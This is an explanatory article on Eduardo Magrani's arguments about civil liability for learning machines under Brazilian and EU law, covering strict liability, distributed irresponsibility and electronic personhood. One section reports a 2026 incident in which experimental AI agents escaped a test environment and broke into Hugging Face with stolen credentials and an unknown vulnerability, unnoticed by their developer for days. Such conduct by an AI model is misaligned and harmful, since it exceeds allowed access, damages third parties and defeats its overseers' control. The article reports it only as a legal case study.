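# Eduardo Magrani on civil liability for autonomous systems and electronic personhood

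## Brazilian liability law and the European Parliament's proposal, up to 2017

Civil liability is the duty to compensate someone for harm. A court normally settles it by finding a person or company whose conduct caused the harm. Eduardo Magrani, a Brazilian scholar of law and technology, considered how this approach may fail when a machine that learns from experience injures somebody in a way that neither its maker nor its owner intended or foresaw. In works of 2018 and 2019, he argued that the manufacturer should pay for the time being, whether or not it was careless, and that a legal status for highly autonomous machines should stay open as a later step. The legal background to his argument was formed by Brazilian statutes of 1990 and 2002 and a resolution that the European Parliament adopted in February 2017.

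Magrani's doctoral thesis, *A Internet das Coisas* (2018), supervised by Caitlin Sampaio Mulholland, passed its examination at the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro (PUC-Rio) in April 2018. It is mainly about privacy and ethics in the "internet of things" (everyday objects with sensors and a network connection), and it discusses liability in that context. His book *Entre dados e robôs* ("Between data and robots") appeared the same year. In 2019 he published a chapter with Priscilla Silva and Rafael Viola, and an article in English, *New perspectives on ethics and the laws of artificial intelligence* (2019), in the journal Internet Policy Review. He was then teaching at FGV Law School, Ibmec and PUC-Rio. The thesis also describes him as a practising lawyer. An undated directory entry, The Legal 500's *Mr Eduardo Magrani*, lists him as a partner at the law firm Demarest and says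 he has a postdoctoral qualification in AI from the Technical University of Munich.

### Liability with and without fault

Under fault-based liability (in Brazil, *responsabilidade subjetiva*), a claimant has to show that the defendant caused the harm by acting, or failing to act, with intent or carelessness. Strict liability (*responsabilidade objetiva*) drops the requirement of intent or carelessness, so a manufacturer that took every sensible precaution can still owe compensation. The claimant must still have suffered harm and must connect it to the defendant's conduct, product or activity, a connection lawyers call the causal nexus. A claimant who cannot trace the harm to anyone in particular therefore gets nothing, an outcome Magrani calls "distributed irresponsibility".

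Suppose a family buys a household robot that learns to move around their flat from their habits. The robot knocks over a visitor, who breaks a wrist, even though the manufacturer had tested it properly and the family had followed the manual.

The visitor's claim starts with Brazil's Civil Code of 2002 (Câmara dos Deputados, 2002). Under article 186, a person commits an unlawful act by violating a right and causing harm through a voluntary act or omission, negligence or imprudence. Article 927 requires anyone who causes harm by an unlawful act to repair it. The visitor would probably lose under these two articles alone, because nobody was careless.

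The sole paragraph of article 927 is more promising because it creates a duty to compensate regardless of fault, both in cases specified by statute and where the defendant's normal activity by its nature creates a risk to the rights of others. It does not list these activities, so a court has to decide whether making or running a learning machine is one of them. Bruno Miragem, a Brazilian jurist whom Magrani quotes at length in the 2018 book, raised this doubt about connected devices in 2017, and the wording of the code does not settle it. Article 931 more directly makes businesses liable without fault for harm that their products cause once in circulation, subject to other cases in special statutes. It does not expressly require the product to be defective.

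The code also covers harm caused by someone or something in another person's charge. Article 932 makes parents liable for harm caused by minor children under their authority and in their company, and employers for harm caused by employees in the course of their work or because of it. Under article 933, parents and employers are liable even if they were not at fault. Article 936 makes an animal's owner or keeper liable for harm it causes, unless they prove that the victim was at fault or that the cause was force majeure, an overwhelming outside event.

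Magrani reported in 2019 a suggestion by Paulius Čerka and colleagues that liability for an AI system might follow the rules for parents or animal owners, in which case it could fall on the users who "trained" the system as well as on its producer or programmers. The family in the example would then pay for the injury to the visitor's wrist. But a court could apply these rules to a robot only by analogy, because a robot is not a child, an employee or an animal. The animal model also focuses on the household that keeps the machine rather than the company that designed how it learns, because a dog has no manufacturer.

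### The consumer code

For most people who buy or encounter such a machine, the stronger statute is the Consumer Defence Code, the Presidência da República's *Lei Nº 8.078, de 11 de setembro de 1990* (1990). Its broad definition of "products" includes immaterial goods, so it may cover software. Article 12 makes the manufacturer, producer, builder and importer liable, regardless of fault, for harm caused by defects in a product's design, manufacture, assembly or presentation, or by inadequate information about its use and risks. A product is defective when it lacks the safety that people can legitimately expect. To decide this, courts consider how the supplier presented the product, what uses and risks people could reasonably expect, and when it went into circulation.

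Under paragraph 3 of article 12, the manufacturer avoids liability if it proves that it did not put the product on the market, that there is no defect, or that the consumer or a third party was exclusively to blame. Magrani draws from the literature the problem that a victim may be unable to prove that an AI product was defective, or that the defect already existed when the product was made. The wording of article 12 shifts much of that difficulty to the manufacturer, which has to prove the absence of a defect. The manufacturer can still argue that the robot was as safe as anyone could expect on the day of sale and developed the dangerous behaviour later, in the family's flat. The 1990 code has no provision for products that change their own behaviour after delivery.

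Article 14 applies a similar rule to defective services, which would cover a machine whose decisions come from a paid online service. The supplier's defences are that the service had no defect, or that the consumer or a third party was solely to blame. Under paragraph 4, the personal liability of liberal professionals such as doctors and lawyers still depends on fault. If a doctor relied on a diagnostic program and harmed a patient, the patient's claims against the doctor and the program's supplier would therefore face different tests.

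Several other provisions help the visitor with the broken wrist. Article 17 treats all victims of the event as consumers, even those who bought nothing. Article 6, item VIII, allows a judge to reverse the burden of proof in the consumer's favour if the claim is plausible or if the consumer is at a particular disadvantage in proving it. The judge decides this case by case, so a claimant cannot count on it in advance. Where several parties caused the harm, articles 7 and 25 make them jointly liable, so the victim can claim the whole sum from any one of them. If a component caused the harm, its maker and the company that built it into the product are both liable. If nobody can identify the manufacturer, the retailer is liable instead (article 13). Article 27 gives victims five years to claim, counted from when they know of the harm and who caused it, whereas the general period for compensation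 claims in the Civil Code is three years.

These tools are fairly strong and already answer part of the question of who pays, but they do not cover everyone. A company that builds an autonomous machine for its own warehouse has put no product on the market, so a passer-by injured by the machine would probably have to rely on the risk clause in article 927 of the Civil Code. Joint liability is also useful only once the victim can show that the defendants or their product contributed to the harm.

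### How Magrani's book applied the consumer code

Brazil had no specific statute on the internet of things or AI when Magrani wrote the 2018 book, so he examined how far existing laws could apply, beginning with the consumer code. He read articles 12 and 14 as requiring those responsible for a connected device to compensate the consumer when it does not function as expected. His example was the Nest thermostat, which is supposed to learn a household's routine. A user had complained that it ignored manual commands and left the house too hot or too cold until the system itself changed the temperature. Magrani thought this could damage someone's health, and that the company would then owe compensation.

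The example mixes up two things that the code separates. Article 12 is about safety and applies only once the cold house has made somebody ill. A thermostat that just works badly falls under article 18, on faults of quality, which gives the supplier up to thirty days to fix the fault before the consumer can choose a replacement, a refund or a lower price.

Magrani was more cautious about article 8, which allows only products whose risks are normal and foreseeable given their nature. A literal reading might keep many learning machines off the market. Connected products will fail, he wrote, and it is better that they fail early, while engineers can still repair them. He proposed reading the code broadly to distinguish risks inherent in a device from wholly unexpected ones. He worried that alarm about connected products would put people off them and discourage innovation. He also wanted developers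 to do more as devices became more autonomous and less predictable, in particular to test them under controlled conditions before sale.

In a footnote he connected this to development risk, a danger that the most advanced science could not have revealed when the product went on sale. He asked how a consumer could foresee a danger that even the manufacturer could not. He quoted the argument that manufacturers profit from the activity and can insure against such losses or spread them through the price. Article 12 contains no express exemption for development risk, though a manufacturer could try to argue for one from its reference to when the product entered circulation.

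Most of the cases in these pages concern insecure devices, and only a few involve autonomous ones. For example, Germany banned a talking doll, My Friend Cayla, in 2017 as an illegal surveillance device, and an Austrian hotel went back to ordinary keys after hackers got into its electronic locks. Such cases are not a hard test of the consumer code, since a company that sells a doll through which strangers can talk to a child has arguably been careless in the ordinary sense. Magrani thought Brazil probably needed to update the code or pass a specific law for connected devices and AI, but that the existing provisions applied directly to both in the meantime.

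### The European Parliament's resolution of 2017

European lawmakers, by contrast, approached the harder case by starting with the machine's autonomy. The European Parliament adopted the resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), procedure 2015/2103(INL), on 16 February 2017. The Parliament's summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives the vote as 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions. Mady Delvaux had steered the draft through the Committee on Legal Affairs, which presented it in January as a *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017).

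The resolution did not change anyone's legal position. Normally only the Commission, the European Union's executive body, proposes legislation, but Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows Parliament to ask it for a proposal. As EUbusiness explained before the vote, the Commission can refuse but must give its reasons.

Parliament reasoned that the more autonomous robots become, the harder it is to treat them as simple tools of a manufacturer, owner or user. Existing rules covered harm that a claimant could trace to a specific human who could have foreseen and avoided it. Parliament expected those rules to fail where a robot takes its own decisions, because they would not identify who should pay. However, it also acknowledged in the preamble that manufacturers, operators, owners or users could be strictly liable for what a robot does, which makes the gap in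 the rules seem narrower. Parliament answered that the EU's 1985 product liability directive covered only manufacturing defects and required the injured person to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. The objection about proof has less force in Brazil, because article 12 of the consumer code allocates the burden of proof differently.

The European Parliament left the central issue open, asking the Commission to determine, after an in-depth evaluation, whether to apply strict liability or a "risk management approach". Parliament took strict liability to mean that the victim must prove only the damage and a causal link to the robot's harmful functioning. The risk management approach focuses on the person who could have minimised the risk and dealt with its consequences, whether or not that person was negligent.

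Parliament proposed that, once the responsible parties are known, their liability should in principle be proportional to the instructions they gave the robot and to its degree of autonomy. The longer a robot's training and the greater its capacity to learn, the greater its trainer's responsibility should be. Parliament also warned against confusing skills that come from training with skills the robot learns on its own. It did not explain who is responsible for the self-taught skills, except to insist that for now "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot".

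Paragraph 59 lists the solutions that Parliament wanted the Commission to examine when assessing the impact of a future law:

- compulsory insurance for certain categories of robot, which producers or owners would take out, much as car owners do;
- a compensation fund with a wider purpose than paying for harm that no insurance covers;
- limited liability for a manufacturer, programmer, owner or user who pays into the fund, or who jointly takes out insurance;
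- either one general fund or a separate fund for each category of robot, with a one-off fee at the time of sale or regular payments over the robot's life;
- a public register in which a robot's number leads to its fund, the contributors and any limit on liability for damage to property;
- in the long run, a specific legal status, so that at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots could be "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

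Magrani was interested in the last item, electronic personhood, as a possibility for later. Parliament gave it less weight than insurance or registration. In an annex on the content of the law, Parliament recommended compulsory insurance, a fund to back it up and a register of advanced robots, but did not mention electronic persons or limited liability for those who pay into a fund.

Limited liability would also have needed careful drafting. Elsewhere in the resolution, Parliament insisted that, except for damage to property, a victim should not recover less merely because a non-human agent caused the harm. Limited liability would meet even more resistance in Brazil, where article 25 of the consumer code forbids contract terms that exclude or reduce the duty to compensate, and article 28 allows a judge to disregard a company's separate legal personality whenever it obstructs compensation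 for consumers.

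## 2018: why harm by an autonomous system can leave nobody liable

Under strict liability, a victim does not have to prove carelessness but must still connect the harm to a person, a product or an activity. In 2018 Magrani argued that learning machines can make this connection extremely hard to prove. He made the argument in his book and, in nearly the same words, in an English article that the journal *Revista Direitos Culturais* accepted that November.

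### Aircraft, aviation and a chatbot

Magrani's argument begins with a distinction from the Dutch theorist Peter Kroes. A technical artefact is an object made for a practical purpose, such as an aircraft. A sociotechnical system is a network of people, institutions and devices that together produce a result, such as aviation as a whole. After a crash, investigators have to ask what each participant could control or influence. Magrani thought they might well find several contributions so entangled that no single one explains the crash. He expected the same of robots and learning programs, whose behaviour also depends on the people and devices around them.

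Learning adds to the problem by making systems less predictable. People have lived with chairs and glasses long enough to know the risks, but Magrani calls learning programs not yet "domesticated". His main example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn conversation from its users. Within a day it was posting racist, sexist and antisemitic comments, and Microsoft shut it down. The company blamed users who had exploited a vulnerability. Magrani sided with Marty Wolf and two colleagues, who had argued in 2017 that this was no excuse. In their view, developers should test such a program in a controlled setting before releasing it to the public, and should have monitored Tay closely for its first 24 hours.

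Tay is good evidence that a learning system can surprise its makers, but poor evidence that a victim would have nobody to sue, since one company built, released, ran and withdrew the chatbot. The same is true of Google Photos, which in 2015 labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas. Magrani also mentions a Google translation system and two Facebook negotiating bots that had reportedly developed languages of their own, but he describes no injury in either case. He reports no claim that failed because the claimant could not trace the cause of the harm, so the liability gap was a prediction when he wrote.

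### From many contributors to no defendant

Designers also control only part of what happens. Magrani quotes Brent Mittelstadt and colleagues, who observed in 2016 that when engineers assemble a system from modules, there may be no person or group that fully understands how it will respond to new inputs. Control passes gradually from the programmer to the algorithm and its surroundings. Magrani reproduces a table from a 2017 UNESCO report on robotics that shows how this affects responsibility. For a robot that chooses from a fixed set of options by strict criteria, the table lists only the producer as responsible. For a robot with room to decide for itself, it lists the designer, manufacturer, seller and user, but does not indicate how they should divide the responsibility.

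Magrani concluded that under the law of the time there might be no traceable causal link between the harm and the conduct of any person or company. He called this distributed irresponsibility, and in a note he equated it with what other authors call the "problem of the many hands" and the "accountability gap".

These ideas overlap but differ. The UNESCO report describes many hands as a problem of dilution, in which everyone shares responsibility and so no one is fully responsible. Mittelstadt and colleagues' accountability gap arises when several parties could be to blame at once. In both cases the victim can point to parties who may be liable, perhaps too many, and joint liability already deals with that by letting the victim claim the whole sum from any party that contributed. Distributed irresponsibility is harder on victims because they cannot link the harm to any of those parties.

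The argument also conflates unpredictability with untraceable causes. Unpredictability mainly weakens claims based on fault, because nobody is careless for failing to prevent what no one could have foreseen. It does not in itself break the causal link. If a robot falls on someone, the robot caused the injury, however surprising the fall. Causation becomes hard to establish when there are many contributors and no record of what each of them did. Magrani did limit his claim somewhat, accepting that under existing rules the machine's creators would usually be responsible for harm that comes from intent, negligence, a manufacturing defect or bad programming.

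He also quoted M. C. Elish of Columbia University on a different failure, the "moral crumple zone". Just as part of a car absorbs the force of a crash, the human closest to an automated system can take the blame when the whole system malfunctions. People harmed by a confusing system may therefore sue the wrong person, or have nobody to sue. A rule that only makes it easier to find somebody to sue would not prevent the first problem.

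### The liability models he considered

Magrani considered several existing ways of assigning liability and found none sufficient. The simplest treats the machine as a tool, so the person on whose behalf a programmer created the program must ultimately be liable for whatever the machine does. Following Paulius Čerka and colleagues, Magrani cited article 12 of the United Nations convention on electronic communications in international contracts for this principle.

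Article 12 is much narrower. It only prevents a contract from losing its validity solely because no human reviewed what an automated system did. The wider principle comes from *Legal aspects of electronic commerce* (2006), an explanatory note by the secretariat of UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission. The note applies the principle to "any message generated by the machine" and doesn't mention physical harm. The secretariat also anticipated Magrani's problem. It wrote that attributing a system's actions to a person assumed that the system would stay within its preset programming, and that future systems might learn from experience and modify their own instructions. It also warned against reading article 12 as giving a computer rights or obligations. The convention is therefore weak authority for a rule about injuries.

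Magrani also considered the comparison with parents, and in 2019 he added animal owners. In 2018 he objected that machines had begun to train themselves. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, had mastered chess in four hours from the rules alone and then beaten the best chess program. But this objection defeats the analogy only if liability depends on who did the teaching. Brazilian parents have to pay whether or not the child learned the behaviour from them, and a company that sets a program to train itself still chose to do so.

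Magrani took a model based on foreseeability from Gabriel Hallevy's 2010 article on the criminal liability of AI. Under this model, a programmer or user is liable if the harm was a natural and probable consequence of their conduct and they acted with intent or negligence towards a result they could have predicted. It leaves nobody liable when neither could have predicted the result, which is the situation that worried Magrani. The number of such cases depends on how precisely a court describes the result. For example, someone at Microsoft could have predicted that Twitter users would teach its chatbot Tay insults, though not the particular posts Tay would write.

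Finally, he discussed a 1990 article on expert systems in which George S. Cole examined four kinds of tort claim. Cole thought product liability applied only partially at best. It required that the AI be a product sold by the defendant, that it reach the injured person without substantial change, and that a defect in it cause the harm. Liability for services fitted better, but the law had hardly defined it. Cole thought malpractice, which would hold programmers to the standards of their profession, was promising, although programming was not officially a profession in 1990. Magrani thought this was no longer an obstacle.

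Cole preferred negligence as the basis for liability for the time being. Magrani answered that negligence is difficult to apply when some errors are unpredictable or even unavoidable, and that courts had not yet defined what care the creator of an AI owes. This objection seems right, but Cole's doubts about product liability carry less weight in Brazil, where the consumer code already extends strict liability to services and requires the manufacturer to prove that the product was not defective.

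### Mulholland's presumption for a whole group

The Brazilian answer closest to Magrani's problem came from his supervisor, Caitlin Mulholland, in a 2010 work on presumed causation. Her "alternative causality" applies when a single activity caused the harm but nobody can establish which one, because several members of a group were each doing something that could have caused it alone. The victim has to prove only the harm and that it resulted from a certain activity of a certain group. The law then presumes the causal link for the group as a whole.

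In the passage Magrani quotes, each activity counts as a cause only in proportion to the probability that it caused the harm. Suppose any one of three companies might have caused a loss of 100,000 reais, with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent. On this reading, they would owe 50,000, 30,000 and 20,000 reais. If the last company has closed down, the victim recovers 80,000. Under joint liability, either of the other two would owe the full 100,000, but the victim would first have to show that the company had contributed to the harm.

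Magrani praised the idea and thought it would resolve some cases. He found it insufficient for complex sociotechnical systems, where harm comes from the combined actions of people, institutions and intelligent devices, so focusing on "the economic group" might not allocate liability fairly. His point about structure is sound, because alternative causality assumes one hidden cause among several candidates, whereas the contributions in his aviation example cause harm only in combination.

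The rest of the objection is less convincing. Mulholland's words, as Magrani quotes them, refer to a group that carries on an activity, and only his paraphrase limits this to an economic group. His complaint also concerns fairness among the participants, which he wanted to settle by looking at each one's sphere of control. But a victim mainly needs somebody to pay, and the companies can argue about their shares afterwards.

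### A home-care robot

Suppose an elderly man buys a home-care robot that helps him out of his chair. The manufacturer built the body, and another company supplies the movement software as a paid online service. Over several months, the robot learns that when he grips its arm, he wants a quick, hard pull. A visiting friend rests her hand on the robot's arm to steady herself. The robot pulls, and she falls and breaks her hip. Both companies had tested their work properly, and the man had followed the manual.

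Her claim against the man fails because he was not at fault. On these facts, fault-based claims against the two companies fail for the same reason, although a real court might not accept the facts so readily. Her lawyer would argue that a competent tester should have checked what the robot does when a stranger takes its arm.

Her strict liability claims survive. The consumer code protects her even though she bought nothing, so she can sue the manufacturer for a defective product and the software company for a defective service. She can also rely on the Civil Code's rule on products in circulation, which does not expressly require a defect. Causation is not difficult to prove here, because the robot's arm pulled her over and she does not have to explain why the software produced that movement.

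The companies would dispute the defect. The manufacturer could argue that the robot pulled nobody hard when it was sold and learned to do so later from its owner, who liked being pulled hard. The visitor could reply that the design allowed the robot to apply to anyone what it had learned from one man, and had done so from the start. Her argument looks stronger, and it addresses much of Magrani's worry about proving that a defect existed at the time of production, since how a machine learns is part of its design. Blaming the owner would not help the manufacturer much either, because that defence works only if he was exclusively to blame, which is hard to maintain when the company sold the robot to learn from him.

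In a footnote, Magrani asked whether a self-taught machine's harmful conduct would by itself prove a defect. If Brazilian courts held that it did, the consumer code would cover nearly every such injury. Otherwise, a judge would have to decide how much safety people can legitimately expect from a machine that changes with use.

In a variation of this case, the visitor lies unconscious at the foot of the stairs, and nobody saw her fall. The house has the robot, automatic lights and a motorised stair gate, which come from different companies and exchange signals. The gate opened because the robot had signalled that the landing was empty. The robot was using a sensor in the lights, which had switched themselves off to save power. Each company shows that its device worked as the manual describes. The visitor may be unable to prove that any product was defective, which signal led to her fall, or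 even that she did not simply trip.

Distributed irresponsibility describes this second case well. A judge could still reverse the burden of proof in her favour, and joint liability would help her once she had shown that one company contributed to the harm. Mulholland's presumption might help too, but a court would have to treat three unrelated suppliers as a group merely because their devices were in the same house. The remaining gap is therefore mostly harm that arises from the interaction of products, none of which is clearly defective. Liability is also doubtful when no one has put the machine on the market, because the victim may have only the Civil Code's risk clause to rely on. These two gaps cover much less than all unpredictable harm by learning machines.

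### California's suit against OpenAI

An incident in July 2026 belongs to the second of these areas because it involved experimental AI models that OpenAI was still testing. Agents running on the models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human had ordered the attack. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that, according to OpenAI, its AI used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. According to the state's complaint, hundreds of agents took part over roughly two and a half days, and OpenAI said it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

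This has many of the features that, on Magrani's account, should make liability hard to assign. California nevertheless named its defendants in November. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, along with a hundred placeholders for unknown defendants. One business had developed the models and was running the tests, so the hundreds of agents did not create hundreds of separate candidates for liability.

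The state alleges that OpenAI was at fault because it knew its models behaved unpredictably, removed safeguards during experiments, and tested the models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, which made the attack "entirely foreseeable". For Magrani, unpredictability made liability harder to establish, but the state treats it as evidence of carelessness, much as critics of Microsoft did over Tay. No court has yet tested these allegations. Boone quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

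The suit is much less informative about compensation. The state is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up profits from the conduct in question. The title of the complaint from the California Attorney General's Office mentions no damages for Hugging Face, which would have to claim and prove its own losses. In Brazil, a company in Hugging Face's position might be unable to use the consumer code, because OpenAI could answer that it had not put the experimental models on the market. The company would then have to prove carelessness or persuade a court that testing such models is, by its nature, an activity that puts other people's rights at risk.

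## 2019: strict liability for manufacturers and a scale of machine autonomy

Magrani's 2018 book reviewed the existing models of liability without choosing one. He came closer to choosing in a 2019 chapter with Priscilla Silva and Rafael Viola, and he reused part of its argument in his English article. The chapter compares strict liability with fault-based liability, which economists call a negligence rule. According to the chapter, strict liability protects victims better and gives AI developers a strong reason to prevent harm. Magrani concluded that the manufacturer should be liable "for the time being", and he used a scale of machine autonomy to suggest when that rule might no longer be suitable.

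### The economics of the two rules

The reasoning comes from a 2004 book by the American economist Steven Shavell. Suppose a hypothetical robot has a 10 per cent chance of causing a loss of 2,000 reais during its life. The average loss per robot, which economists call the expected loss, is 200 reais. The manufacturer can spend 100 reais on a sensor that cuts the chance to 2 per cent and the expected loss to 40 reais. The sensor is worth adding because it costs 100 reais and reduces the expected loss by 160.

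Under strict liability, the company pays for every loss. It expects to spend 200 reais per robot without the sensor and 140 with it, so it adds the sensor. Under a negligence rule, it also expects to pay 200 without the sensor, if courts consider it careless to leave the sensor out. With the sensor, it pays only the 100 reais for the sensor itself, because a careful company owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it adds the sensor under this rule too.

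| Rule | Company's expected cost without the sensor | Company's expected cost with the sensor | Victims' uncompensated loss with the sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 200 | 140 | 0 |
| Negligence | 200 | 100 | 40 |

The rules therefore differ in who bears the last 40 reais of expected loss, and Magrani is right that strict liability favours the victim. His point about incentives is weaker, since the company would install the same sensor under either rule. He also wrote that under strict liability there is a level of precaution at which the company eliminates the harm. Such a level may exist, but the company will not always pay to reach it. If removing the last 2 per cent of risk cost another 60 reais, the company would save money by leaving the risk and paying the expected 40 in compensation.

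He noted that a negligence rule gives victims more reason to be careful, because they bear the losses that nobody's carelessness caused. This matters for an owner who can read the manual and install updates, but much less for a visitor who has never seen the robot before. Strict liability can also take a victim's carelessness into account. Article 945 of Brazil's Civil Code reduces the compensation of someone whose own fault contributed to the harm.

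### What the comparison leaves out

A better argument about incentives is that strict liability affects how many robots the company sells. Suppose each robot earns 120 reais before the company pays for sensors or accidents. Under a negligence rule, the company pays only for the sensor, so it makes a profit of 20 reais per robot and sells as many as it can, even though the sensor and the remaining accidents together cost 140. Under strict liability, it would lose 20 reais on each robot, so it would have to raise the price, improve the design or stop selling.

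The negligence figures are also correct only if a court can tell whether the sensor was worth adding. If judges wrongly thought it unnecessary, the company would save 100 reais by leaving it out, and victims would bear the full 200. Under strict liability the company makes that judgement itself, with better information than a court would have.

Brazilian courts have begun to face this difficulty. Mulholland (2026), in *A responsabilidade civil por danos em decorrência do desenvolvimento, aplicação e uso*, describes a professional announcer's October 2024 appeal in São Paulo. He alleged that an advertisement made with a Microsoft AI tool had used his voice without permission. The trial judge had dismissed the claim because the voice was AI-generated. The appeal court held that using a commercial AI tool does not remove the user's duty of care, and sent the case back for experts to compare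 the voices. No specific rule applied, so the court had to work out from general principles how careful such a user should be.

The defect requirement is a bigger problem for Magrani's argument. In the economic model, a strictly liable company pays for every loss, but under the consumer code it pays only if the product was defective. A robot with every worthwhile sensor may well be as safe as people can legitimately expect, in which case victims would bear the last 40 reais.

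In *Am I an Algorithm or a Product?* (2019), the Israeli legal scholar Karni Chagal-Feferkorn describes an algorithm that has to decide whether to treat a group of 100 patients, only one of whom needs treatment. Treatment would do 10 units of harm to each of the other 99, or 990 in all, while leaving the one patient untreated would do 100. The algorithm is right to treat nobody, so one patient suffers badly from a decision that involved no defect. In Brazil, that patient might have to rely on the Civil Code's rules on products in circulation or risky activities.

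Strict liability can also make useful products too expensive. Chagal-Feferkorn cites Shavell himself, who argued with A. Mitchell Polinsky that product liability raised the price of the vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus so much that too few people received it. The two economists also reviewed studies in which claimants received only 37 to 57 per cent of what defendants paid. These examples are American, and costs may differ in Brazil. Chagal-Feferkorn thinks the danger is greatest for machines that already outperform people, because suppressing them leads to avoidable deaths. Magrani wanted future rules to avoid a "chilling effect" on innovation, but he did not weigh that effect against the benefits to victims.

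### From the Roomba to the robo-doctor

Chagal-Feferkorn asked which machines still suit product liability law. Part of her answer uses the OODA cycle (observe, orient, decide, act), which the military strategist John Boyd devised to explain how people and organisations win in uncertain conditions. A machine observes by collecting information, orients by analysing it, decides by selecting a course of action, and acts by carrying it out.

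Chagal-Feferkorn counts only the stages that people have not fully dictated, because even an electric drill goes through all four. It registers that someone has pressed the button, checks the safety lock, "decides" to start and drills. She compares two radiotherapy machines, one real and one imagined. Therac-25, which gave six patients overdoses between 1985 and 1987, killing three, took its settings from an operator and followed its program, including its bugs. Its imagined successor would choose which medical data to read, learn how much weight to give them, and select the dose, so its manufacturer could foresee and control much less of what it did.

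Her table applies eight questions to four machines. The last, the robo-doctor, is a hypothetical system that does everything a physician does. Each "yes" suggests that product liability fits the machine less well.

| Question | Roomba vacuum cleaner | Autopilot | Self-driving car | Robo-doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are its success rates impossible to measure? | no | no | no | no |
| Is it responsible for more than two OODA stages? | no | no | yes | yes |
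| Does it choose what type of information to collect? | no | no | unclear | yes |
| Does it choose its own sources? | no | no | no | yes |
| Do its sources keep changing, as medical research does? | no | no | no | yes |
| Does it replace professionals in a complex field? | no | unclear | unclear | yes |
| Are its decisions a matter of life and death? | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Does it have to decide in real time? | no | yes | yes | unclear |

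Magrani adopted the table to grade machine autonomy. The closer a machine comes to the robo-doctor, he wrote, the more reasonable it becomes to consider new forms of liability, or even a legal status for the machine. Until then, the manufacturer should be liable under the logic of consumer law. He thought this logic might no longer apply once robots became more independent and performed all four OODA stages.

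Magrani reads Chagal-Feferkorn loosely, since she rejects autonomy as the test for whether a machine needs a special liability regime. She argues that autonomy can be measured in several ways, that each is a matter of degree, and that the results can be absurd. A Roomba replaces a human cleaner and chooses its own route, yet hardly needs special liability rules. She asks instead whether a machine's features interfere with the purposes of product liability, chiefly making products safer and compensating victims. Her conclusion is also more modest than Magrani's. Machines with few such features can stay under product liability, and she leaves open what should replace it for the others. In an earlier paper, she preferred to judge algorithms that replace professional judgement by a standard of reasonableness, as courts judge human professionals. That is close to a negligence rule, which would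 leave victims with losses that Magrani wanted manufacturers to bear.

As machines become more independent, one of his two reasons for strict liability, encouraging precautions, also gets weaker, while the other, compensating victims, gets stronger. Suppose the 100-real precaution now cuts the chance of an accident only from 10 to 9 per cent. It saves 20 reais, so no company would pay for it under either rule. Victims then face an expected loss of 200 reais instead of 40, so they need compensation more. This is a reason to keep the manufacturer liable unless someone else will pay. Manufacturers may also still be able to make such machines safer. As Chagal-Feferkorn points out, a company that can measure its failure rate can try different designs until the rate falls, even if it cannot explain why one works better.

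### Control and responsibility

Magrani wrote that human responsibility becomes more remote as a robo-doctor's decisions become more independent of human action. That makes sense if responsibility depends on fault, but under strict liability, having little control over a particular decision is not in itself a defence.

Magrani thought a manufacturer would bear more responsibility if it programmed the robo-doctor to consult a human whenever its confidence fell below a set level. That would give a company that wanted to pay less a reason to leave the human out. Strict liability avoids this, because the company pays in either case and gains from any check that prevents more harm than it costs. Magrani may have meant moral responsibility, but in this passage he does not separate it from the duty to compensate.

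Elsewhere in the article, Magrani favoured sharing liability among everyone in the sociotechnical system, according to what each could control or influence. He did not specify whether victims would have to collect each share separately or the manufacturer would pay first and recover part of the money from the others. Under the first version, victims would have to prove who controlled what, and distributed irresponsibility would return. The second is compatible with his rule for manufacturers, and Article 13 of the consumer code already lets whoever pays the victim claim from the other responsible parties according to their part in causing the harm.

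### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In 2019 Magrani thought no robot was yet autonomous enough to replace people completely in complex work such as a doctor's. An AI has since taken over a small part of that work. In a state-approved pilot that began in Utah on 5 October 2026, an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reported that month in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

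From the 101st patient onwards, the AI assesses the case, selects a treatment and issues the prescription before any physician has looked at it. On a literal reading, it already passes Magrani's threshold of four stages. Chagal-Feferkorn's questions place it much lower on the scale of autonomy. It replaces a professional, but acne treatment is rarely a matter of life and death, nobody needs it within seconds, and the short list of treatments means people have dictated much of the decision, so product liability should suit it fairly well.

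Suppose the AI prescribes the same unsuitable cream to the 50th, 300th and 800th patients, and all three suffer burns. If the company's responsibility shrank as human control decreased, the 800th patient would have the weakest claim for an identical injury. Under Brazil's consumer code, the company would owe all three compensation if its service was defective. The 50th patient could also sue the physician who approved the prescription, but would have to prove the physician was careless.

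### The European Union's choice

The European Union has adopted a rule similar to Magrani's interim rule, with no exception for highly autonomous machines. Its revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) replaces the 1985 directive that the European Parliament had found inadequate for robots. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

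The directive treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm caused by that behaviour. The maker of the home-care robot that learned to pull hard would therefore find it hard to avoid liability by arguing that the robot had learned to do so.

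If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the claimant need only show that it is likely. The court must then presume it unless the defendant disproves it. The manufacturer can still avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control. Makers of learning systems will presumably try to use this defence, which member states can remove only within limits.

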